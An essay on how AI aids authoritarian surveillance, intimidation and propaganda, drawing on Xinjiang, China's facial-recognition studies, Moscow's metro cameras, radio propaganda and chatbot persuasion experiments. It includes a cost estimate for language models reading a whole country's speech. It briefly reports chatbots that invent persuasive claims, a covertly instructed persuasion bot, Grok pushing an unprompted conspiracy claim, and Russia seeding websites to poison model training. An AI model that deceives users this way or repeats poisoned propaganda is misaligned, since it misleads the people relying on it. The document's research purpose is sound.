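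Acting on the results is harder to automate. A computer can refuse a train ticket or freeze a bank account in a moment, but an arrest still needs officers willing to make it, and a trial needs a court. Sania and colleagues use the term "anticipatory repression" for coercion, intimidation and harassment before any opposition has formed. Better predictions would give a government many more chances to do this, but police officers would still have to spend time on each visit.

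### What it would cost to read everything

Suppose a government wanted a language model to read everything that 100 million people say. Recordings of American university students suggest an average of about 16,000 spoken words a day. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and English needs about 1.3 tokens per word. The total is

100 million people × 16,000 words × 1.3 tokens × 365 days ≈ 759 trillion tokens a year.

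In July 2025, Google charged $0.10 per million tokens of text read by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. At that price, reading the whole country's speech would cost about $76 million a year, or 76 cents per person. Text the model wrote cost $0.40 per million tokens, so a summary one-hundredth as long as the original would add only about $3 million.

A cheap model would make more mistakes than a better one, but the government could use it to sort everything and send the most suspicious 1 percent to a model that costs fifty times as much. That second reading would add about $38 million.

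Human readers could not do this at any realistic price. At 250 words a minute, reading one person's daily speech would take 64 minutes, so a reader working eight hours a day could cover seven or eight people. Covering 100 million people would take more than 13 million readers working every day. The Stasi never tried anything like this. A force that made up the same share of a population of 100 million would have about 500,000 staff and 840,000 informers. At $20,000 a year each, the staff alone would cost $10 billion, about 130 times as much as the first reading by AI, and they would still miss most of what people said.

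The comparison makes AI look better than it is in two ways. First, the $76 million covers only reading. The government would also need a microphone near everyone, most likely in their phones, and software to turn the recordings into text. At 150 words a minute, 16,000 words is about 107 minutes of speech. OpenAI charged $0.006 a minute when it began selling transcription in 2023. At that price, transcribing the country's speech would cost about $23 billion a year, some 300 times as much as reading it. A government running its own software could pay far less, but transcription might still cost more than reading. Typed messages need no transcription, so they would be much cheaper to monitor, provided the government could get past any encryption.

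The other is that the Stasi's informers went to the parties and church groups where people talked, noticed who looked uncomfortable, and could steer a conversation towards politics. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, note that police still cultivate informants and infiltrate dissident groups, even though digital surveillance has become far more pervasive. AI accounts like those in Ball's scenario might take over some of this work online, but not in person.

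### Must anyone actually be watching?

In the late eighteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed a prison called the panopticon. A guard in a central tower could look into any cell, but the prisoners could not see the guard, so they would have to behave as if somebody was always watching. Festic and colleagues apply this idea to the internet, arguing that people's sense of being watched matters more than whether anyone is watching them.

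The evidence on chilling effects supports this up to a point. Snowden's disclosures and Karpa's reminder changed only what people had in mind, without increasing the NSA's surveillance or the Kazakh government's powers. A government might therefore frighten people with cameras that do not work, or by greatly exaggerating what its AI can do. Kazakhstan may have benefited from a similar effect in 2019, when it made people install a certificate that let the authorities decrypt some of their internet traffic. The certificate was active for only about three weeks, but Karpa argues it signalled to the public what the government could do.

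Believing they are watched is not enough to change people's behaviour if they do not also expect to suffer for what they say. That may be why teaching Austrian students about data collection did not significantly change what they did. People can also easily test whether a government is only pretending to watch them. Someone criticises the president in a private message and nothing happens, so they do it again, and their friends notice. To keep people afraid, a government has to catch some of them, and it must be able to find the few who are brave enough to speak out first. Real surveillance helps with both. AI also makes a bluff harder to dismiss. An East German could reasonably assume that the Stasi had no time to listen to every phone call, but that assumption is no longer safe when AI can read a person's messages for less than a dollar a year.

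A ruler who advertises surveillance will learn less from it. Dictators already struggle to find out what people think, because censorship and rigged elections hide it from them too, and open monitoring gives people another reason to lie. In Kazakhstan, the reminder had its largest effect on people who followed foreign media, whose opinions a nervous government would probably most want to know. AI could ease this problem by letting governments rely less on what people say and more on whom they meet and where they go, which are harder to fake every day. But those are weaker clues to what people think, since someone who visits a dissident every Sunday may be a conspirator or a relative.

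## Where do governments use AI to watch and intimidate, and does it work?

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China. Since late 2016, the government has subjected them to intensive surveillance and mass detention. Police have detained people for reasons as slight as a few phone calls from a sister abroad. By 2019, up to one million people were in "political education" camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) calls credible. Journalists and human rights groups have documented the surveillance in detail, but it is much harder to show that AI has reduced dissent in Xinjiang or anywhere else.

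### Xinjiang's policing platform

The main software is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers information about residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, obtained a copy of the officials' phone app for the platform, and a German security company reverse-engineered it. They could not log in to the central system, so their findings show what officials had to collect and check, but not exactly how the platform chose people to investigate.

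The platform draws on street cameras, some with facial recognition or night vision, and on "wifi sniffers", devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also receives data from checkpoints and from the visitor registers of schools and housing compounds. It tracks the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles, monitors electricity use and petrol stations, and apparently uses records of parcel deliveries. Much of the other data comes from officials. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 of them to visit homes, where they enter details such as a resident's height, blood type, car and political affiliation. The authorities have also collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65. They can link all these records to one person through a national identity number.

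The app lists 36 types of person who need special attention. Some are religious, such as unofficial imams and people who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others have no obvious connection with religion or violence, such as people who use an abnormal amount of electricity, have given up their smartphones or seldom use their front door. The app also marks 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Criteria this broad are bound to produce many false positives, but officials had little reason to avoid such mistakes. Official documents for the campaign said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken".

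Little of this required advanced AI. Much of the platform seems to have run on simple rules, such as investigating anyone driving a car registered to someone else. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system also used more sophisticated analysis. AI did more in collecting data, where cameras recognised faces. Sania and colleagues report that the cameras also fed algorithms designed to detect Uyghurs, and they contrast this advanced surveillance with the crude rules for deciding whom to detain.

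### From a flag to a camp

When the platform flags someone, it sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. The official questions the person or their relatives, may search their phone, and reports whether the person seems suspicious. Officials then decide, without a court, whether to send the person to a camp, confine them to their home, or bar them from public places or from leaving the area.

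A secret bulletin, published in English as Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2019), says the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to "education and training", placed 706 in criminal detention and put 2,096 under surveillance. They could not detain another 5,508 for the time being. At that rate, officials would have sent a million people to the camps in 64 weeks, though that week may not have been typical. The bulletin was among documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which reported that the Chinese government called them "pure fabrication and fake news". China's embassy in London said the centres offered vocational training to prevent terrorism.

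The bulletin also describes the platform's mistakes. When officials went to check, they found that some people had moved away, some had phones or identity cards in another person's name, and some had died but somebody else was still using their documents. The authorities called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to track them down, so an error in the records could make a person look more dangerous.

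A second leak shows why people ended up in the camps. Human Rights Watch (2020) obtained a list of more than 2,000 people whom officials in Aksu prefecture had detained between 2016 and 2018, apparently after the platform flagged them. One woman, "Ms. T", had received four calls from a foreign number. When researchers rang it, her sister answered. Officials detained one man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. They detained others for repeatedly switching off their phones or for being "untrustworthy". Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10 percent of cases, but the list contains no allegations of violence even in those. Most of these people were relatives of someone who had shared banned material or whom the police had already detained for terrorism.

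People, not software, set the number of arrests. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that every locality had a quota. To fill it, officers arrested drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they thought lazy, then accused them of extremism. Later, the number of tasks exhausted the officials, and they began to fake the checks. If the platform lost track of a villager, they would ask him, "You didn't go anywhere?", and record that he had been working in his fields. By 2019, the official said, "nobody is doing this work properly".

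That is one person's account, but hurried checks have also been reported outside Xinjiang. Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that when a program called Lavender recommended someone in Gaza as a military target, Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds on the person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military says its analysts verify that targets meet the criteria in international law. In Xinjiang, the platform also helped to control the officials who used it. Supervisors tried to prevent slackness by scoring officials' work through the same app, and minority officials who seemed disloyal risked detention themselves.

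Officials have since used it to control people through dependence too, by using its data to vet them for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes. In Turpan, they used the data to choose people they considered politically reliable for a scheme that sends Uyghurs, often under coercion, to factories elsewhere in China.

Former residents describe the kind of fear that would stop people from resisting. They told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. Some did not know which apps or files could get them into trouble. Many of the offences were years old, so good behaviour now did not guarantee safety, though open resistance would surely have been more dangerous. Obedience did matter inside the camps, where people who talked back were sent to stricter sections.

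This evidence doesn't show how much the software itself contributed. A government that locks up as many as one in 13 people in a population will frighten the rest with or without facial recognition. There is also no reliable count of protests in Xinjiang before and after the platform arrived. Censors delete posts about protests there at some of the highest rates in China, according to Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights.

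### Facial recognition and protest across China

The best evidence that AI reduces dissent comes from a nationwide study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It combines nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. It identifies which police and security agencies bought facial recognition, and when, in 344 prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces.

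Police buy more AI where there has been unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that when unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Prefectures with more AI might therefore have more protests even if the AI was reducing them, so a simple comparison between prefectures would be misleading.

To get around this, the economists used the weather. They took 18 measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, from local weather stations, and had an algorithm find the combinations that best predicted unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. This gave them a score for how favourable the weather in each prefecture was to protest. Since neither the police nor the protesters choose the weather, good protest weather acts like a random push towards unrest. The economists could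 then ask whether the same push produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, their equation is

unrest = b₁ × AI + b₂ × weather + b₃ × (weather × AI) + other factors,

with unrest, AI and weather all measured in standard deviations from their averages. They estimated b₂ at 0.92 and b₃ at −0.23. In a prefecture with average AI, a one-unit improvement in protest weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 units. In a prefecture with one unit more AI than average, it raised unrest by only 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69 units, which is a quarter less.

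The effect was larger where police had combined AI with high-resolution cameras. A one-unit increase in the two combined cut the influence of the weather by at least half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that recognising people matters more than filming them. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services also made no significant difference. This is evidence against the possibility that prefectures with modern, capable governments just happened to buy more AI and also have fewer protests. Police forces that bought AI hired fewer new officers a year later, and assigned a larger share of their recruits to desk jobs rather than patrols.

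The estimate's margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half, and the estimate applies only to unrest that varies with the weather. In a three-month period with average protest weather, one more unit of AI was associated with about 0.15 fewer events per prefecture, compared with an average of 2.4. That figure probably understates the effect, because police buy AI where they expect trouble, but the study does not show that facial recognition prevents a quarter of all protests in China.

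Other explanations remain possible. Prefectures that bought more AI may also have policed protest more harshly in other ways, since the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. The economists checked for some of these differences, including past unrest, police hiring and the career ambitions of local leaders, and none explained the result. Tighter control could also have kept some protests out of the news, but the pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently.

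More seriously, the study cannot separate the effect of fear from that of prevention. Facial recognition may keep people at home for fear that the police will identify them, or it may help the police arrest the organisers before the next protest, which would not be control through fear. The data also end in 2020, before language models could read a country's messages. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

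### The protests that still happen

People in China continue to protest despite this surveillance. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) has recorded 15,820 acts of dissent since June 2022. The second-quarter count rose 18 percent to 805 in 2024 and then to roughly 1,540 in 2025, before falling 45 percent to 846 in 2026.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, see the continuing protests as a reason to doubt that digital control works as well as people fear. They wrote in June 2026, before Freedom House published the fall, but their main point still holds. The monitor still records hundreds of events every quarter, so AI surveillance has not made collective protest impossible.

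The record is still consistent with surveillance deterring some people, because nobody knows how many protests there would have been without it. If a housing slump doubled the number of protests people wanted to hold and surveillance deterred a quarter of them, the number of actual protests would still rise by half. China has had a housing slump. Protests over unpaid wages were 60 percent more common in the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year than a year earlier, according to Freedom House, which links the rise to a slowing economy.

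The kind of protest also matters. Homeowners led 36 percent of the events in the second quarter of 2026, workers 24 percent and rural residents 18 percent. Homeowners mostly complained about property managers, for instance over unreasonable fees. People who share a building or an employer already know one another and can see who else is angry, so they can act together more easily than strangers with the same political opinion. Quarrelling with a property manager is also less dangerous than demanding a new government. Surveillance could be failing to stop these disputes while still deterring people from challenging the Communist Party. Even that deterrence has limits, since some protesters openly criticised the national leadership during the unrest over COVID controls in 2022.

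Some protests are hard for the police to detect in advance. Since 2024, Freedom House has recorded at least 28 cases in which a death or another personal tragedy brought hundreds of people together, usually to accuse local officials of responding badly. When a crowd forms within hours over a stranger's misfortune, there is much less advance evidence for software to find by watching known dissidents or searching messages for plans.

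The fall in 2026 is also weak evidence that surveillance works. In February, China's internet regulator ordered platforms to remove or hide material that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half, and it blames censorship for much of the drop in its own count. Censorship on that scale could lower the count by about 45 percent even if people protested as often as before, but it could also hide a real decline. The monitor is better at showing that many people still protest than at measuring whether protest is rising or falling.

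### Moscow's metro and American number plates

Russia's best-known system is Sfera, a facial recognition network in the Moscow metro. The authorities presented it as a modern way to pay fares, but it draws on passport records and other government databases. By 2022 it had helped the police find and detain 141 people for taking part in protests, according to reports that Sania and colleagues cite. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun. The 141 detentions are documented, but the evidence for the holiday arrests comes from the people who said they were arrested. It is reasonable to infer from their accounts that the police were using Sfera to prevent protests.

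Arrests like these could be an effective deterrent because they remove the people most likely to protest and show everyone else that protesting even once can have consequences for years. But Russia's wartime crackdown on critics and the media began in the same period, and no study has separated the crackdown's effect from that of the cameras.

In the United States, the concern is that cameras installed to fight crime will be used for other purposes. Flock Safety, a private company, sells cameras that read number plates, which local police, businesses and homeowners' associations use in more than 6,000 cities. Sania and colleagues cite reports that private owners share their data informally with law enforcement, which gives federal agencies a way around state laws that restrict how the data is used. Officers must record why they search the data, but investigators found that many entries were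 too vague to check. Some national police databases linked to the cameras contain outdated or wrong information, so a match can lead the police to stop the wrong driver.

*Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) mentions scrutiny of tools being developed to help US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) choose whom to deport. The number-plate network and the loopholes in its rules are well documented, but these tools are still in development, so they are evidence only of what the government wants to do. Any effect on dissent is even less certain. Immigrants who fear deportation may well avoid protests, clinics or complaining about an employer, but they could fear ordinary raids just as much, and nobody has shown that AI has made them less likely to speak out.

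The American case also differs from the others in its checks on surveillance, which matter for how much people fear it. Journalists have exposed misuse of the cameras, and people can challenge it in court and at elections. Those checks are often slow or weak, but in Xinjiang a person whom the platform flags has no access to a lawyer.

### How the tools spread

Digital repression has increased, and not only in dictatorships. Steven Feldstein and Shreya Joshi report in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that the average score on an index of surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Scores rose in China, Russia and Myanmar, which were already repressive, but also in the United States, Argentina and Italy. The number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91, but this is weak evidence that repression spread, because some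 countries will be above the average whatever the overall level of repression.

Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a big factor in the increase. They say its main users in 2021 were a small number of repressive states, but falling prices have since made it affordable for governments with far fewer resources. The timing fits, but the index includes many things that need no AI, such as switching off the internet. It also measures what governments do, not how citizens respond. Feldstein and Joshi point out that in Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones forced their leaders from office in years when average repression was rising.

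Companies from several countries supply the tools. An Associated Press (2025) investigation found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state over 25 years, selling billions of dollars of technology to the police, the government and surveillance firms. Landasoft, a former IBM agent, copied IBM software and built a platform on it that marked hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists, according to the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*. IBM says it ended its relationship with Landasoft in 2014 and has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. As late as 2022, Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold storage and cloud software to police in the two regions, or to organisations that gave data to the police.

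China now exports its own systems. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals by Chinese facial recognition companies. A company's chance of starting to export roughly tripled after it won a police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years, companies with such contracts had also produced about ten more software products than would otherwise have been expected, some for commercial customers. Buying AI to suppress protest at home therefore seems to have helped the industry sell abroad. Other countries export these systems too, and the same records include sales from Germany to China and from Israel to Brazil.

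Carrozza and colleagues argue that this trade may matter most in countries that are only partly authoritarian, because AI helps established autocracies less than it helps leaders who are still trying to become autocrats. China added AI to a system of control that took decades to build, with neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations that reached into everyday life. A government without such a system can now buy facial recognition, cameras and software as a package. Myanmar's military government is an obvious customer, but Carrozza and colleagues also mention interest from Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia.

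This is an argument about where the risk lies, not a measurement, and some of the Chinese evidence counts against it. Xinjiang's platform depended on 200,000 officials to visit homes and on police willing to make arrests. Elsewhere in China, cameras without facial recognition did not detectably reduce unrest. A weak government that buys a surveillance system may have too few people to act on its alerts. But Chinese police forces hired fewer officers after they bought AI, so the technology may reduce the number of people a government needs.

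An aspiring autocrat might need to identify only a few hundred organisers, journalists and opposition candidates to win the next election, which takes far fewer officers than Xinjiang's campaign. Carrozza and colleagues warn that a facial recognition network is hard to remove once a government has connected it to the national identity database, so even if the leader loses, the next government will probably inherit it.

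## Can AI propaganda persuade or frighten whole populations?

In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, said the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Fears about AI propaganda often rest on a similar belief, that whoever controls a powerful new medium controls what people think. Researchers have since measured the effects of radio propaganda in two of the worst cases in history, and found them real but much smaller than Goebbels claimed.

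### Radio in Nazi Germany and Rwanda

German radio carried little politics until 1929, when the democratic government added news that favoured its own side and kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis ran the stations. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these two abrupt changes to estimate how radio affected the Nazi vote. They calculated each place's radio reception from the position and power of the transmitters, then compared how the vote changed in places with good and poor reception.

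Radio hurt the Nazis at first. They won 18.2 percent of the vote in September 1930, and the economists estimate that they would have won 22.3 percent without it. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, they won 43.9 percent, about 2.9 points more than they would have without radio. Those points were roughly a quarter of their gain since the previous November. By then they had also arrested the Communist leaders and attacked their opponents' meetings, so radio was only one of several advantages.

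Once the dictatorship was secure, its broadcasts led more Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities and to send anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which Adena and colleagues judged partly by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In places without that history, radio reduced both the letters and the deportations. They conclude that the broadcasts changed some people's minds, in one direction or the other. If the broadcasts had only shown people that they could denounce Jews with impunity, denunciations should not have fallen anywhere.

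Hitler's speeches seem to have achieved less. He made 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) compared places he visited with similar places he did not, and found a negligible effect on the Nazi vote. The exception was the presidential run-off of 1932, when Hitler campaigned intensely for a month and his 84-year-old opponent made no public appearances. Even then, according to IFLScience, his rallies gained him only one or two points where he held them. Comparing places would miss any effect that newspapers spread nationwide, so the speeches may have mattered more than these results suggest.

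In Rwanda in 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM called for the killing. It tried to frighten its listeners by reporting rebel atrocities, accusing local Tutsis of conspiracy and describing the murders as self-defence. It also made clear that the government would not punish the killers.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compares Rwandan villages with better and worse reception of RTLM, a radio station that called for genocide in 1994. Hills blocked the signal in some villages and not in others, more or less at random. Villages with better reception had more people prosecuted for taking part in the genocide, while reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference. The study attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 percent of the total,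 to RTLM. The effect was concentrated among the militias. The study estimates that the station accounts for nearly three in ten of the people prosecuted for organised violence, but only about 7 percent of those prosecuted for killing or attacking people on their own. Most of the additional militia members lived in villages near those with good reception, which suggests that a few listeners recruited their neighbours.

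The political scientist Scott Straus thinks even informed observers have exaggerated the station's role. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he points out that the surviving broadcasts became most extreme from mid-May, when most of the killing was over. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. About 85 percent of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said a local official or a group of violent men had recruited them in person, and some said these men had threatened them.

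*Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, on the website of the American free-speech group FIRE, criticizes the estimate itself. It argues that good reception is a poor measure of listening, because Rwandans often gathered to listen wherever the signal was best. It adds that a village's reception hardly helps to predict how much violence took place there. The objection about listening is more serious, because it leaves real doubt about who heard the broadcasts. The weak prediction matters less, since a cause of one-tenth of the violence would not improve a prediction much anyway.

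The two sides are closer than they look. Straus calls the effect of radio marginal but real, and 15 percent of the people he asked said it led them to attack. In both accounts, radio stirred up a minority already inclined to violence, who then recruited or coerced the rest.

### Propaganda that nobody believes

Propaganda can help keep people obedient without convincing any of them. If a government can fill every newspaper with absurd praise of its leader and nobody dares to laugh in public, readers learn that the government is strong and that everyone else knows it too.

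Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* reports a 2016 experiment on 598 internet users in China. Some participants saw one of three real examples of crude propaganda: a gushing poem about Xi Jinping, a vicious editorial about a businessman who had criticised the government, or a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers had enjoyed a widely mocked television gala. Compared with a control group that saw none of these, they thought worse of their country and government and were keener to move abroad. They were also less willing to protest, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

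Some participants may only have become more careful about admitting they would protest. But they had just criticized the government more frankly than the control group, so caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Huang expects this kind of propaganda to help a regime in the short run but weaken it later, because it uses up public goodwill and works only while the state looks powerful.

Chinese state newspapers also print veiled threats. Readers understand "social stability" and "harmony" as codewords for repression, and the Workers' Daily, a national paper for ordinary readers, uses them more around the anniversaries of separatist unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang. Most people in distant provinces do not know these dates, and the police there are no harsher on those days, so a fall in protest there is probably due to the threats. Between 2009 and 2016, doubling the references to stability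 or harmony roughly halved protests in those provinces over the following week.

That is a large effect for a few words in a newspaper, but such effects fade quickly. Across autocracies, the odds of a protest are about 10 percent lower the day after a burst of pro-government propaganda, and half of that reduction disappears within two to five days. Rulers can't make up for this by threatening people constantly, because people get used to threats and stop believing anything else the newspaper prints. People can also take a threat as a sign that the government is worried. On 26 April 1989, the People's Daily warned the students in Tiananmen Square that there would be "no peace" unless they dispersed. The next day, tens of thousands of people joined them.

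A less provocative way to frighten people is to let them read about the punishment of others. *Broadcasting Out-Group Repression to the In-Group*, which draws on a million articles from six Chinese propaganda newspapers, found that the papers publicize the repression of Uyghurs to urban elites on each anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre. The camps in Xinjiang may therefore help deter people in Beijing from protesting, even if they are in no danger of being sent to one.

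AI can write endless propaganda of this sort, but that may not frighten people much more. The message is frightening because only a powerful government could force it on everyone, and producing more articles does little to show that power. AI could do more by making threats personal. In January 2014, people near the protests in Kyiv received a text message saying they were registered as participants in a mass disturbance. The protests grew, and the president fled a month later. But everyone got the same message, so they could guess that nobody had looked at them individually. A government that used AI to read private messages could write to each person about what they had said the night before. That would be much harder to dismiss, though it might make people angry as well as afraid.

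### What chatbots can do in seven minutes

Unlike a radio broadcast, a chatbot can answer objections, and most of the recent research on AI persuasion concerns conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which involved 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. How developers trained and instructed a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size or whether it tailored its arguments to the person. Extra training in persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent.

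These methods worked by getting the model to produce more facts and figures, or what looked like them. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models in these experiments were persuasive mainly because they could produce relevant-sounding evidence faster than anyone could check it. That counts against the popular fear that AI will find each person's psychological weak point. A government that didn't care about accuracy would find these methods easy to use.

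Changing an opinion is different from getting someone to act on it. In a later study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the first experiment, people who had discussed a petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

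The second experiment compared eight tactics, including some that people associate with manipulation, such as stirring up emotion, making people imagine how they would regret doing nothing, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. All eight raised signing. Using every tactic together raised it by 23.7 points. Of the single tactics, giving people information about the issue was the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, and it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Stirring up emotion raised signing by an amount between these two, so it was not especially effective.

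The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause and the behaviour of people who already did. The effect on behaviour resembles that of RTLM, which seems to have moved people who were already close to acting. A regime could use AI in the same way to turn quiet supporters into informers or vigilantes. But denouncing a neighbour is a much bigger step than signing a petition, which takes almost no effort. The experiments also tried to get people to act, whereas a frightened government mostly wants to keep them passive.

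### When frightening messages work

Researchers have extensively studied fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a danger. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to take a person from the middle of a group to about the 61st percentile. They worked better when they stressed that the danger was serious and that the listener was personally at risk. Telling people how to avoid the danger also helped, as did asking for a single action instead of a lasting change.

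A warning not to attend Saturday's march fits this description well. Prison is a serious threat, the police know who you are, and staying home for one day is easy and keeps you safe. A demand for lifelong loyalty is a poor fit. The evidence on obedience discussed earlier suggests that the warning also loses its force if people who stay home get arrested anyway.

Much of this research concerns health, however, and people have little reason to be angry with a doctor who warns them about smoking. Police threaten harm that they would inflict themselves, and in Zimbabwe people who saw repression became angrier as well as more aware of the risk. So a government's threat might work less well than an equally frightening health warning, although a government can carry out its threats.

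### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The persuasion experiments described so far paid people to have a conversation about politics. In ordinary life, people can end the conversation or never raise the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters. They built their own chatbot with web search, voice and most other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it.

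The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of the participants to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the ordinary assistant. The third group also used the ordinary assistant, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

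Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

The covert campaign failed mainly because it had few opportunities to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned it, although they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60 percent by the end. Even if the whole effect came from that 60 percent, the few passing remarks they saw would have moved each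 of them by less than 0.06 standard deviations.

Users may notice if a chatbot pushes a message harder. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. People can also learn to be suspicious. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people, in which a short general warning that someone may have told a chatbot to persuade them made the chatbot's arguments less effective.

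The covert experiment covered one policy, in a country where people could read about it elsewhere, so its results may not apply to a government that controls every source. Direct conversations can have some lasting effect. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Their opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. Getting people to have the conversation at all seems to matter much more than hiding its purpose.

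### Fake crowds and state campaigns

Much state propaganda is meant to distract people or mislead them about what others think. China's government has long had people, many of them officials, post on social media to distract the public at awkward moments. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, calls this flooding. She told Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that there is plenty of evidence of China and other governments trying to use AI for such campaigns.

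AI makes it possible to run thousands of accounts that each have a name, a history and a consistent personality, and that reply to one another. These accounts could help a ruler even if they changed nobody's opinion of him. Granovetter's and Kuran's models imply that whether people join a protest depends on how many others they expect to see there. A person who complains about the governor and gets twenty replies from apparent neighbours defending him may conclude that nobody else is angry. The same accounts could spread rumours of arrests, or announce so many false protests that people stop believing announcements of real ones.

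The weak point of AI propaganda is reach. In May 2024, OpenAI published its first detailed account of covert campaigns that had used its models. It described five, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of impact. A rating of 2 means that posts appear on several platforms but real communities do not pick them up. OpenAI had an interest in reassuring people, and the models were far cruder than today's. But the operators struggled to get anyone to read their posts, and better writing solves only part of that problem.

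Some governments have begun to aim propaganda at AI models instead of directly at people. According to Roberts, Russia has put large numbers of websites online in the hope that AI companies will collect the text and train their models on it. If that works, the propaganda reaches people through a chatbot they already trust, even if they never visit the websites. The danger grows as people come to rely on a few models for information.

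A government may not need to persuade people if it can confuse them. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford who works with Roberts, points to a theoretical economics paper in which rival interests take over the media. Readers in the model are fully rational, but they learn less because they can no longer tell which reports to believe. Such confusion helps a government that wants people to stay at home, because a photograph of a full square cannot bring others out to protest if they assume it is fake. But the confusion would also make the government's own claims harder to believe.

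### Censorship in Chinese apps and models

In September 2025, a live broadcast from Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. The clip spread around the world, but censors in China quickly suppressed discussion of it. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a man who sent a colleague a joke about it on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The message appeared on his computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

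Nobody told the man that his joke had broken a rule. If his messages were often censored without his knowledge, he might conclude that his friends were not interested in politics. Invisible censorship of private messages can therefore make people feel alone even when they are not frightened.

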